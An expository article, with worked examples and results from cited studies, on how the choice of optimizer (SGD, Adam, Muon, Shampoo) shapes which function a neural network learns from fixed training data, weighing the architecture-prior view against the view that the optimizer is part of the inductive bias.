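# How the choice of optimizer changes the function a neural network learns from fixed data

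## What it means for an optimizer to change the function

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. The weights are the numbers that determine what the network computes. For example, an image classifier turns an image into a label by multiplying and adding according to its weights, layer after layer. Training starts with random weights and a training set, which is a collection of inputs with their correct outputs. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, and the gradient of the loss lists how steeply the loss would rise if each weight grew slightly. The optimizer uses this list to make a small change to the weights that should lower the loss. This process repeats, often for many thousands of steps.

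Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) write in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the field has mostly judged optimizers by speed. If the loss had a single lowest point, every optimizer that worked would end up there, and only speed would matter. But large networks usually have far more weights than training examples, so a great many settings of the weights, called interpolating solutions, fit every example. These solutions agree on the training set but can disagree on any other input. The learning algorithm therefore determines which one the network reaches, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.

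Networks that fit the same training data can disagree drastically on new inputs. Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), replaced the labels in image datasets with random ones and trained standard networks on the result. With the same architecture and optimizer as before, the networks still reached zero training error, but they did no better than chance on new images. A network that can memorise arbitrary labels can also fit an ordinary training set mixed with test images that have been given deliberately wrong labels. Some weights therefore get every ordinary training example right and those test images wrong. Training on the ordinary set alone does not find these weights, though researchers dispute whether the optimizer is largely responsible.

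### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The training set is a single example with input (2, 1) and correct output 15. Any pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 15 fits it perfectly.

A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on one example, with input (2, 1) and target 15, and both weights start at zero. The gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent moves w₁ twice as fast as w₂ and reaches (6, 3). An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient entry moves both weights equally and, with small enough steps, reaches (5, 5). Both solutions have zero loss, but they are different functions because they output 3 and 5 on the new input (0, 1).

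If the gradient-following optimizer starts at (0, 5) instead, it arrives at (4, 7), which also fits the data and outputs 7 on the new input. Here, changing the starting point moved the prediction further than switching optimizers did. Any experiment that claims an optimizer effect has to account for the effect of the starting point.

### Different weights, different functions, different test error

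Two trained networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output the same. Because the map from weights to functions, called the parameter-function map, is many-to-one, the distance between two networks' weights is poor evidence that their functions differ.

Comparing functions requires a set of inputs to compare them on. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) fix a test set and define a network's function by the labels it gives there. For a two-class problem, the function is a string of zeros and ones, one digit per test input. All the networks they count have zero training error, so they all give the same labels on the training inputs.

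Two different functions can have the same test error. If one network gets images 1 to 5 wrong out of a hundred and another gets images 6 to 10 wrong, both score 95%, but they disagree on ten images. Adam and SGD can therefore be equally accurate on a benchmark and still learn different functions. Different test errors on the same test set do imply different functions, and different functions imply different weights, but different weights can also produce the same function.

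Whether a test reveals a difference between two learned functions also depends on its inputs. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a small network with two optimizers that both fit the data perfectly. The learned functions differed on combinations of input source and output source that were absent from training, but a test set made up only of combinations seen in training would have shown no difference.

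### The update rules

Write θ for the weights, g for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, a positive number that scales each step. Gradient descent is

θ ← θ − ηg

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same rule but estimates g from a small random batch of examples. SGD with momentum steps along a decaying sum u of past gradients, where γ is a number below one, commonly 0.9:

u ← γu + g
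θ ← θ − ηu

Sign descent discards the size of each gradient entry, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly η:

θ ← θ − η sign(g)

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced what became the default optimizer for much of deep learning. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Both averages start at zero, which makes their early values too small. At step t Adam corrects for this by setting m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ), and then updates

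θ ← θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Kingma and Ba suggest η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε prevents division by zero.

On Adam's first step, the averages are m = (1 − β₁)g and v = (1 − β₂)g². The corrections cancel the leading factors, leaving m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so the update is ηg/(|g| + ε). If ε is zero, g/|g| is the sign of g, and the first step is a sign-descent step. If β₁ and β₂ are also zero, every step of Adam is a sign-descent step. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses both identities, which are why theorists so often study sign descent to learn about Adam.

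With the averages in use, later steps can differ in size. A weight whose gradient stays steady keeps moving by about η, while a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign has a small m̂ relative to √v̂ and barely moves. In the two-weight example, the gradients keep their 2:1 ratio, but dividing by √v̂ removes it, so Adam with ε = 0 moves toward (5, 5), as sign descent does.

Adam's ε matters more than its purpose suggests. If ε is much larger than √v̂, Adam divides every weight's step by nearly the same constant and turns into SGD with momentum. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) emphasizes this point. It defines an optimizer as an update rule together with the settings the experimenter can tune, so Adam with ε left at its default and Adam with ε tuned are different optimizers. The phrase "the bias of Adam" is therefore imprecise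 unless the settings are given.

AdamW differs from Adam in its treatment of weight decay, the practice of shrinking all weights slightly at each step. With plain SGD, adding a penalty on the squared weights to the loss has the same effect as shrinking them directly. With Adam it does not, because the penalty's gradient passes through the division by √v̂ and weights with large gradients shrink less. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, took the shrinkage out of the gradient. In the form now common, with λ as the decay strength, the rule is

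θ ← θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − ηλθ

Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix W instead of a list of separate numbers. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength, its singular value. Muon accumulates gradients into a momentum matrix B, decomposes it as B = USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values, and drops S:

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

Every direction present in the update now has strength one. Exact decomposition at each step would take too much computation, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which uses a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Dragutinović and colleagues develop their theory for a simplified version, Spectral GD, which uses exact decomposition and no momentum.

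Muon and sign descent both even out an update, but they can have very different effects on its weak directions. For example, the gradient matrix with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05) has singular values 10 and 0.1. Gradient descent moves a hundred times further along the strong direction than along the weak one. Sign descent replaces all four entries with 1, which gives a matrix with singular values 2 and 0, so it doesn't move along the weak direction at all. Spectral GD, which Muon approximates, steps along the identity matrix and moves equally far along both directions.

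In practice, a network "trained with Muon" is trained by two optimizers. PyTorch's *Muon* documentation restricts the method to the two-dimensional weight matrices of hidden layers and assigns biases and embeddings to a standard method such as AdamW. Training for large language models also rescales Muon's steps to roughly match the typical size of AdamW's. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports a target size of 0.2 for Moonlight and Kimi K2 and 0.18 for DeepSeek-V4.

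### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An experimenter can attribute a difference in function to the optimizer only if the networks share the same training data, architecture and initial weights, or at least initial weights drawn from the same distribution. The experimenter also has to compare the networks at the same training loss.

Speed benchmarks deliberately break the last condition. They give every optimizer the same budget and compare which reaches the lowest loss. The faster optimizer's network then fits the data better, so some of the difference in outputs comes from its training having progressed further. Mingard and colleagues instead stop each run at the first epoch, or pass through the data, at which the network classifies every training example correctly. This is much better but still imperfect, because two networks can both be 100% correct at different losses.

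Using the same learning rate for two optimizers does not make them comparable. A rate of 0.001 typically limits Adam's step to about 0.001 per weight, whatever the size of the gradient, while SGD's step at that rate depends on the gradient. Choi and colleagues argue for tuning each optimizer separately over its own range. When they did so, Adam never did worse than momentum, which contradicted earlier studies that had tuned little besides the learning rate. However, choosing settings by validation accuracy favors functions that do well on the validation set for both optimizers, which may hide differences that less selective runs would show.

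Differences in weight decay can be mistaken for effects of the optimizer. Adam had a reputation for generalising worse than SGD on images, but Loshchilov and Hutter traced a major part of the deficit to software libraries that implemented weight decay as a penalty on squared weights. Decoupling weight decay from the gradient-based update improved Adam's test error by 15% in relative terms. The best strength of weight decay also varies between optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked eleven optimizers on language-model training and found that the best value was about 0.6 for Lion, a relative of sign descent, and about 0.1 for AdamW.

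Batch size changes how noisy the gradient is. Mingard and colleagues found that changing the batch size altered which functions Adam reached, and that changing the learning rate could compensate. Wen and colleagues disagree with another benchmark about whether Muon beats some refinements of AdamW. After an initial investigation, they attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Their own runs used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the other benchmark's most heavily tuned runs used 100,000 or fewer.

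Stopping training at a different time can reverse the result of a comparison between optimizers. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate decayed towards the end of training. In one demonstration, Pascanu and colleagues started all optimizers from identical weights, used the same batch size and tuned each optimizer separately. But they stopped training according to test error, which does not equalise the training loss.

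### Three distributions and the question between the two views

Even a well-matched pair of runs proves little, because two runs of the *same* optimizer from different random starts usually give different functions. The comparison has to be between distributions. Mingard and colleagues set out three, for a function f and a training set S:

- The function prior, P(f), is the probability that randomly drawn initial weights compute f.
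- The Bayesian posterior over functions, P_B(f|S), is the function prior restricted to functions that fit S and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.
- The optimizer distribution, P_OPT(f|S), is the probability that training with a given optimizer from random initial weights ends at f.

The posterior does not depend on the optimizer. One could in principle sample from it by drawing random weights repeatedly and discarding every draw that gets a training example wrong. Suppose only two functions fit S, with prior probabilities 0.03 and 0.01. Their posterior probabilities are then 75% and 25%. If an optimizer reaches the more probable function in 75% of its runs, it has shown no bias of its own between the two, but if it reaches that function in only 20% of its runs, it is clearly biased toward the other.

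The question is how closely the optimizer distribution matches the posterior, and whether the remaining difference matters. Mingard and colleagues measured a close match on small image and text tasks and concluded that the architecture mostly determines which function the network learns, with the optimizer having a second-order effect. Pascanu and colleagues argue that the optimizer is itself a source of inductive bias, which engineers could design as deliberately as they design architectures.

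## The view that the architecture's prior decides the function

Random weights produce some functions far more often than others. On one view of deep learning, this imbalance is so extreme that almost any search for a good fit finds one of the same few functions, so the choice of optimizer matters little. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) make this argument in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They accept that SGD is good at lowering the loss and may add a few percentage points of accuracy, but they attribute most of a network's success on new inputs to its parameter-function map, which exists before any training.

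### How random weights favour simple functions

A model with two weights shows the effect. It takes one input x, which is 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions: always 1, always 0, copy the input, and reverse the input. Suppose w and b come from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero, so that every direction in the (w, b) plane is equally likely. The model computes "always 1" when b > 0 and w + b > 0. These conditions hold in a 135-degree wedge, or three eighths of the plane. "Always 0" takes up another three eighths, and copying and reversing take up one eighth each. Random weights therefore give a constant function 75% of the time, although only half of the possible functions are constant.

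Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in a network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to 10¹⁰ random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If r is a function's rank by frequency and N = 2¹²⁸, the counts closely followed

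P(r) = 1/(r ln N)

By this formula, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The formula implies probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, but 10¹⁰ draws are only enough to check roughly the top ten of those orders.

The common functions were also simple. The ideal measure here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a function's outputs, but nobody can compute it in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns in a string as one reads along it. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. The researchers had expected the link because of a bound from algorithmic information theory:

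P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

Here K̃(f) is the approximate complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the upper bound on a function's probability by the same factor. A map that gives every function the same probability also satisfies the bound, so the bound does not prove that a map is biased, and researchers have to measure the bias for each kind of network. Mingard and colleagues cite work in which deep tanh networks lose the bias when their initial weights are large enough, so "architecture" in this account includes the distribution of the initial weights.

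A preference for simple functions helps only if the target function is simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their small network on complex target functions, it generalised poorly. The view therefore assumes that real data have a simple structure. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Mingard and colleagues cite an estimate that the images vary along about 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than their 784 pixels.

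### From a biased prior to a bound on test error

Valle Pérez and colleagues turned the prior into a numerical guarantee. Let P(S) be the total prior probability of all functions that fit a training set S of m examples. If a function is drawn from the Bayesian posterior, its average test error ε satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)]/(m − 1)

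If the prior gave every labelling of a two-class dataset the same probability, P(S) would be 2⁻ᵐ and the right-hand side would be close to ln 2. The bound would then allow an error of about 50%, the same as guessing. It can guarantee a lower error only if the prior favours the labels in the training set.

For a convolutional network, a design for images, trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, the bound on the error was 13.4% and the measured error was 2.3%. A bound of 13.4% implies that the prior gives the training labels a probability of roughly e⁻¹⁴⁰⁰, whereas a uniform prior would give them about e⁻⁶⁹⁰⁰. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the bound was 48.5% and the measured error was 32.0%, so the bound guaranteed little better than chance. The bounds still ranked the datasets correctly, and they rose with the measured error as the researchers randomised more of the labels.

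The guarantee covers functions drawn from the posterior, but real networks are trained with an optimizer. To connect the two, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples the weights with zero training error close to uniformly. They tested this assumption on the seven-input network with Adam and another variant of SGD, because plain SGD did not reach zero training error. The probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter, but the researchers wrote that the question needed "much further work".

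### Comparing trained networks with the posterior

Mingard and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, did much of that work. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones in 10,000 MNIST images. They compared functions on 100 test images, which allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, labellings. More than half of these labellings contain between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10²⁵ contains three or fewer.

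The researchers typically trained between 10⁴ and 10⁶ networks from different random weights and counted how often each function appeared. They used a Gaussian process to estimate the posterior, because random weights are far too unlikely to fit 10,000 images for direct sampling to work. As a network's hidden layers become wider, the distribution of its outputs on any fixed set of inputs, taken over random weights, approaches a joint Gaussian calculable from the architecture. They then used standard formulas to condition this distribution on the training labels. Each draw gives one number per test image, and the number's sign gives the predicted label.

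For SGD with a squared-error loss, the researchers trained a million networks and drew a million samples from the approximate posterior. 913 functions appeared in both sets, accounting for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of them made up 90% of the probability under either method. A function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

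Given 10³⁰ possible functions, this match is striking, and it is the best evidence for the view. But the 913 functions are not independent confirmations. Mingard and colleagues found that a few test images were much harder than the rest, and that errors on different images were almost independent. They could predict a function's probability well by multiplying the probabilities of its individual mistakes. Much of the agreement therefore arises because trained networks and functions sampled from the posterior misclassify the same few images at about the same rates. A factor of ten is also a loose standard for judging whether two optimizers differ.

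Mingard and colleagues also tested this view by changing the architecture. They trained convolutional networks with Adam on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, first without and then with max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of the image. With max-pooling, the most probable function, which got one test image wrong, became more probable both in the posterior and among the networks that Adam trained. If the prior mostly determines which function a network learns, changing the prior should change the trained networks in this way.

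The researchers also drew functions from the neural tangent kernel, an approximation to gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with infinitesimal steps. These functions had an average error of 1.69%, between those of the posterior and SGD. But about a third of the SGD runs produced functions that never appeared in ten million samples from the kernel.

Most of these comparisons depend on approximations. With cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, the posterior has no exact formula even for a Gaussian process, and the approximation used instead tends to underestimate probabilities. Mingard and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the posterior probabilities in each comparison by a constant. The constant was 3.59 for the main MNIST network but 115,000 for a recurrent network that classified film reviews. The film-review plot can therefore support the claim that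 the two methods rank functions similarly, but not that their probabilities are the same size.

One experiment estimated the posterior without a Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues trained the seven-input network with SGD on 32 of the 128 input combinations, then drew 10¹⁰ random sets of weights and kept those that fitted the same data. For every target function they tried, the two methods produced functions with probabilities of similar size. With cross-entropy loss, though, SGD consistently favoured the most probable functions more than the posterior did, by about a factor of two. They acknowledge that this can matter for average test error when one function dominates. They also had to choose target functions that random weights produce fairly often, which are favourable cases for the prior, because otherwise too few draws would have fitted.

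### What changes when the optimizer changes

Mingard and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with Adam and three other adaptive optimizers: Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop. They used cross-entropy loss, a batch size of 128 and mostly default settings. The posterior was the same throughout, so any difference between the four came from training. All four correlated strongly with it. Their average errors on the 100 test images were:

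| Optimizer | Stopped at the first epoch with no training errors | Trained for 64 more epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Adagrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adam | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 1.02% | 1.01% |

The researchers also plotted the optimizers' function probabilities against each other, which avoids the Gaussian process and its errors. Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. RMSprop and Adadelta put more probability on the functions with the fewest errors. Training for longer had a smaller effect than changing the optimizer.

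The pairs do not match the similarities between the update rules. Adam and RMSprop both use a running average of squared gradients, while Adagrad sums them from the start of training, so Adam might be expected to behave more like RMSprop than like Adagrad. With a batch size of 32, it did. Its distribution came close to that of RMSprop with a batch size of 128, and its average error fell from 2.20% to 1.13%. Some of the difference between the pairs may therefore come from the default settings rather than the update rules. The effect of batch size also depended on the loss function. With squared error, larger batches lowered Adam's test error.

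RMSprop made fewer than half as many errors as Adagrad, which most engineers would consider a large improvement. Mingard and colleagues call this difference a second-order effect because they separate two questions. The first is why a network with far more weights than examples generalises at all, when most functions that fit the data do no better than chance. The second is how architecture and tuning can improve a network that already generalises. All four optimizers had average errors between 1% and 3%, which is close to perfect compared with the 50% expected from chance, so the differences between them seem to matter little for the first question. The researchers agree that optimizers matter in practice for the second.

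They add that plain gradient descent, without the noise of small batches, generalises about as well as SGD on this scale. If training creates the bias that makes networks generalise, most of that bias must therefore already be present in plain gradient descent, which counts against explanations based on SGD's noise. Neither this result nor the results from the four adaptive optimizers can rule out a bias that all gradient methods share, because those optimizers also follow gradients.

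### Why an optimizer's choices might follow volume

An optimizer does not sample weights at random, so its agreement with the posterior needs an explanation. Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic one that compares two regions of weight space for each function that fits the data. The first region contains the weights that compute the function. Its basin volume, the share of random weights that fall in it, determines the function's posterior probability. The second is the basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which the optimizer ends at the function, which determines how likely the optimizer is to find it. If basin volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, a function with a far larger volume should usually have a larger basin of attraction too. The details of the optimizer might change a function's probability by a factor of two or ten, but that would barely affect a ranking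 that spans dozens of orders of magnitude.

The two-weight model shows how the regions can differ. Suppose its only training example is input 0 with label 1. Two functions fit, "always 1" with posterior probability 75% and "reverse the input" with 25%. Gradient descent takes very small steps and stops as soon as the model fits. Because the input is 0, the gradient for w is zero and only b moves. Half of the runs start with b > 0, so they fit at once, and three quarters of these compute "always 1". In the other half, b rises until it is just above zero. The output on input 1 then depends on the sign of w, so half of these runs compute "always 1". Overall, 62.5% of runs compute "always 1", compared with its posterior probability of 75%.

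Gradient descent still reaches the larger region more often, but it does not reproduce the posterior. With a cross-entropy loss and no early stopping, b would keep growing and every run would eventually compute "always 1". Sign descent would give the same percentages as gradient descent in both cases, because it cannot change w either. Two optimizers can therefore produce the same distribution over functions even when that distribution differs from the posterior.

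Mingard and colleagues compare the argument with a finding from evolutionary biology. The shapes of RNA molecules found in nature tend to be those that random sequences produce most often, because common shapes turn up first in evolution. A different argument, from physics, is that gradient descent with a little random noise eventually settles into a distribution that matches a Bayesian posterior. The researchers are cautious about this second argument because the time required may be prohibitively long and they stop training as soon as the network fits the data.

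### Where the match weakens

If the volume argument is right, the details of the optimizer should matter more when the functions that fit the data have more similar volumes. Mingard and colleagues tested this by randomising 20% of the training labels, which makes the posterior less strongly biased towards functions with few errors. They used squared-error loss and 50 test images. Functions that appeared among both the posterior samples and the trained networks accounted for 99.3% of the samples but only 24.3% of the networks. The optimizer was probably SGD, as listed in the plots and the appendix, although one sentence in the paper gives it as Adam.

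SGD thus found nearly all the probable functions, but about three quarters of its runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample. Its average test error was 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for the posterior. In this case the architecture's prior did not determine which function SGD learned, so the close match on clean MNIST labels does not extend to every dataset that a network can fit. SGD's higher error is also hard to reconcile with the view that SGD has a helpful bias of its own.

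Smaller training sets also weaken the match. With 1,000 MNIST images, the functions in the posterior sample accounted for only about 40% of the networks that Adagrad trained. The correlation grew stronger as the researchers raised the number of images to 20,000. On the film reviews, with a squared-error loss, functions found in both samples made up 77.0% of the trained networks and 54.1% of the posterior samples, though the researchers trained only 2,200 networks. On a set of 301 radar measurements, nearly all the functions Adam found were also in the posterior sample, but the shared functions made up only 43.1% of the posterior. Adam concentrated on a narrower group of functions and had a lower average error, 4.59% against 5.41% for the posterior.

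### Removing the gradient

A more direct way to test whether networks need an optimizer's bias is to train them without gradients. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this with several methods in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). The simplest, guess-and-check, draws random weights repeatedly until a set classifies every training example correctly. Another, pattern search, tries changes to the weights without calculating a gradient. When there were few training examples, these methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

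Guess-and-check is restricted to few examples because each new example rules out more of the random weights, and the expected number of guesses, 1/P(S), soon becomes impractically large. The conference slides for *Loss Landscapes are all you need* show guess-and-check on two classes of MNIST digits with 16 training examples in total. They compare pattern search and a random greedy search with SGD on between 100 and 1,000 examples. The results show that a network trained without gradients can generalise on tasks of this size, but not that random search and SGD learn the same functions.

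*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes these results to the architecture instead of the loss landscape. Its experiments reproduced the effect after replacing cross-entropy with squared error, but not after replacing the standard network with an "unbiased learner", an architecture built to lack the usual preference for simple functions. Random sampling therefore works only when the architecture already makes simple functions common. This fits the account by Valle Pérez and colleagues and counts against the idea that a low training loss is enough by itself.

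Later experiments with random sampling gave conflicting results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that random weights with zero training error generalised poorly in one set of experiments, while estimates made with a method from molecular dynamics supported the volume argument. The two studies used different amounts of training data. To cover the amounts in between, the paper uses a method from statistical physics that estimates how much of weight space has each combination of training and test accuracy, including combinations too rare for random draws to find. In binary networks, across several architectures and datasets, gradient training generally did better than random sampling, but its advantage shrank as the training set grew.

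This fits the trend that Mingard and colleagues saw on MNIST, where more data brought the optimizer and the posterior closer together. It also qualifies the guess-and-check results, because the volume argument should be weakest for small training sets. With few examples, many functions fit the training data, and the optimizer can have more influence on which one the network learns.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove an error bound for what they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule, which picks uniformly at random among all bounded weights that fit the training data. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can closely approximate the true function, and the network in training has width W and depth D. With n training examples, the randomly chosen network has an error of at most wdWD/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

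The proof compares volumes of weight space. A function that is wrong on at least a fraction t of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−tn). Weights that compute such functions and still fit the training data therefore occupy, on average, at most that share of weight space. The large network computes nearly the right function whenever it contains a working copy of the small one and the other units barely disturb it. This constrains roughly wWD weights and leaves most of the rest free. If p is the share of weight space that meets these conditions, the good weights occupy more of the space than the bad ones once tn is well above ln(1/p). Since p is larger when the small network is smaller, simple targets need fewer examples.

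Earlier proofs of this kind mostly required weights from a discrete set or labels without errors. Madhow and Wang allow continuous weights and some corrupted labels, but their guarantee is still loose. For w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 3, the product wWD is 30,000, which is three times the number of images in the main MNIST experiment, before including constants and logarithms. Corrupted labels weaken the guarantee further, and more so in wider networks. For a wide network with 20% random labels, it gives no useful limit on the error.

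The theorem makes no assumption about the optimizer, so it shows that a network can generalise even when the learning rule does not favour any of the weights that fit the data. For the same reason, it does not give the probability that SGD or Adam will reach one function within its error bound rather than another.

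## The view that the optimizer is part of the inductive bias

A network trained to add three-digit numbers might learn the general method of addition or a method that works only for three-digit numbers. Either network could score perfectly on a test set of three-digit sums. Pascanu and colleagues use this example to explain why accuracy on familiar kinds of data is not enough. Fitting the data does little to favour the general method, so learning it depends on an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Engineers usually build such biases into the architecture or the training data. Pascanu and colleagues think the optimizer can also provide them, and that it already affects properties such as how sparse a network's weights are and how easily the network forgets.

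### From different paths to different minima

Pascanu and colleagues draw on research that divides training into two stages. In a short first stage, the weights jump between basins, which are regions of weight space that each lead down to their own minimum. The optimizer can affect which basin the weights settle in, because two optimizers move the weights in different directions even when given the same gradient. In a much longer second stage, the weights descend within one region where the loss is roughly bowl-shaped, and the optimizer mainly affects how fast they do so.

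Pascanu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a popular explanation of why large networks generalise. On this explanation, a large network has so many minima that training finds one close to its small initial weights, and small weights tend to give smooth functions. They point out that this assumes an optimizer that searches locally. An algorithm that took huge steps would not be especially likely to stop nearby. However, the guess-and-check experiments by Chiang, Ni and colleagues suggest that networks can generalise on small tasks without local search.

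In large networks, different optimizers' solutions also do not necessarily lie in separate basins. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the zero-loss weights that satisfy the limits AdamW and Muon impose through weight decay. For a network with two hidden units, they constructed a dataset on which every continuous path between the two optimizers' solutions reaches a squared-error loss of at least 1/2. But in sufficiently wide networks, all the zero-loss weights form one connected set, and the two optimizers' regions within it may or may not overlap.

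They also trained GPT-2-style language models and searched for a path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, after matching up units that play the same role. In one example, the evaluation loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 along the whole path, but the weights changed a great deal. The stable rank of one weight matrix, a rough count of the directions it uses strongly, rose from 60.6 at the AdamW end to 139.9 at the Muon end. The two optimizers had apparently reached different points in the same connected region of low loss. This is enough for the argument of Pascanu and colleagues, which requires the end points to differ but doesn't require a barrier between them. The result doesn't show how much the two models' outputs differ.

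### What a network can represent and what training can reach

Pascanu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a model's effective expressivity depends on the optimizer. They use this term for the set of functions that training can reach, which may be only some of the functions the architecture can represent.

The two-weight model from the first section illustrates this view. Its weights can take any pair of values. But when both start at zero, gradient descent keeps w₁ at twice w₂ and sign descent keeps them equal, whatever the target output. Each optimizer can therefore reach only the functions on a different line in the plane of possible functions.

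Their example is the recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward in an internal state. Theorists have known since the 1990s that recurrent networks are Turing complete, meaning that with suitable weights they can carry out any computation. But the gradient can shrink each time it passes back through a step of the sequence. If it shrinks by 10% per step, less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps. So a network may be able to represent a function that depends on distant items but have almost no gradient for learning it. Pascanu and colleagues conclude that the recurrent networks that gradient descent can reach might not be Turing complete.

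This example distinguishes the functions a network can represent from those training can reach, but it doesn't show that Adam and SGD can reach different functions, because the difficulty affects all the usual gradient methods. Language models provide a more direct case. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left SGD out of their language-model comparison because it does not train GPT-style models effectively in their setting. In practice, Adam reaches functions there that SGD does not, although a much longer run might narrow the gap.

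Random starting weights also weaken the claim. In the two-weight model, gradient descent can reach any solution if it starts in the right place, so a function outside an optimizer's usual reach has a low but nonzero probability under the optimizer distribution. Experiments can test this weaker claim by comparing that distribution with the Bayesian posterior.

### The forgetting experiments

The main experiments by Pascanu and colleagues concern catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. They compare SGD and Adam or AdamW with Shampoo, an optimizer that treats weights as a matrix. If G is the gradient for a weight matrix W, Shampoo accumulates GGᵀ in a matrix L and GᵀG in a matrix R, and then updates

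W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

Adam's preconditioner is diagonal, so it rescales each gradient entry separately. Shampoo's is non-diagonal, so the step for one weight also depends on the gradients of other weights in the same matrix. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) places Shampoo between Adam and methods that use a full preconditioning matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, a full preconditioning matrix would have 10¹² entries, while Shampoo's L and R together have two million.

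If L and R contain only the current gradient, the gradient's singular values cancel and Shampoo's step becomes UVᵀ. Spectral GD, the simplified form of Muon, takes the same step, so results for Muon are somewhat relevant to claims about Shampoo. In *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, Bernstein and Newhouse also leave out the running averages when they describe Adam and Shampoo as steepest descent under different norms.

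In the first experiment, networks with one hidden layer learned three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with its pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. The researchers used ten random seeds and several network sizes, and SGD, AdamW and Shampoo started from the same weights for each seed. After the third task, Shampoo had the best average performance across all three. Because the researchers had stopped training on each task according to its test error, they attribute Shampoo's advantage to less forgetting.

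They also measured the effective rank of the hidden layer's activity in networks with 100 hidden units. The effective rank ranges from one, when all the units rise and fall together, to 100, when they vary independently and equally strongly. Networks trained with Shampoo had a lower effective rank than those trained with SGD or AdamW.

The second experiment trained a two-layer network on pairs of digits, with one epoch on 0s and 1s, then one on 2s and 3s, and so on, without returning to earlier pairs. At the end, the network trained with Adam had high accuracy only on the last pair. The network trained with Shampoo had also lost much of its accuracy on earlier pairs, but it kept some. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not remove the difference. Internal representations of different digits were also more similar to each other in the Adam network than in the Shampoo network.

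### Why a non-diagonal preconditioner might help

Consider two weights with the loss

½[(w₁ − 1)² + 1.8(w₁ − 1)w₂ + w₂²]

Both weights start at zero, and the minimum is at (1, 0), so only w₁ needs to change. But the gradient at the start is (−1, −0.9), so gradient descent moves w₂ almost as fast as w₁ and has to bring it back later. A diagonal correction for curvature makes no difference, because the curvature along each weight is the same. A full correction moves straight from (0, 0) to (1, 0) because it also uses the off-diagonal entry, 0.9, which measures how much changing one weight alters the other's gradient.

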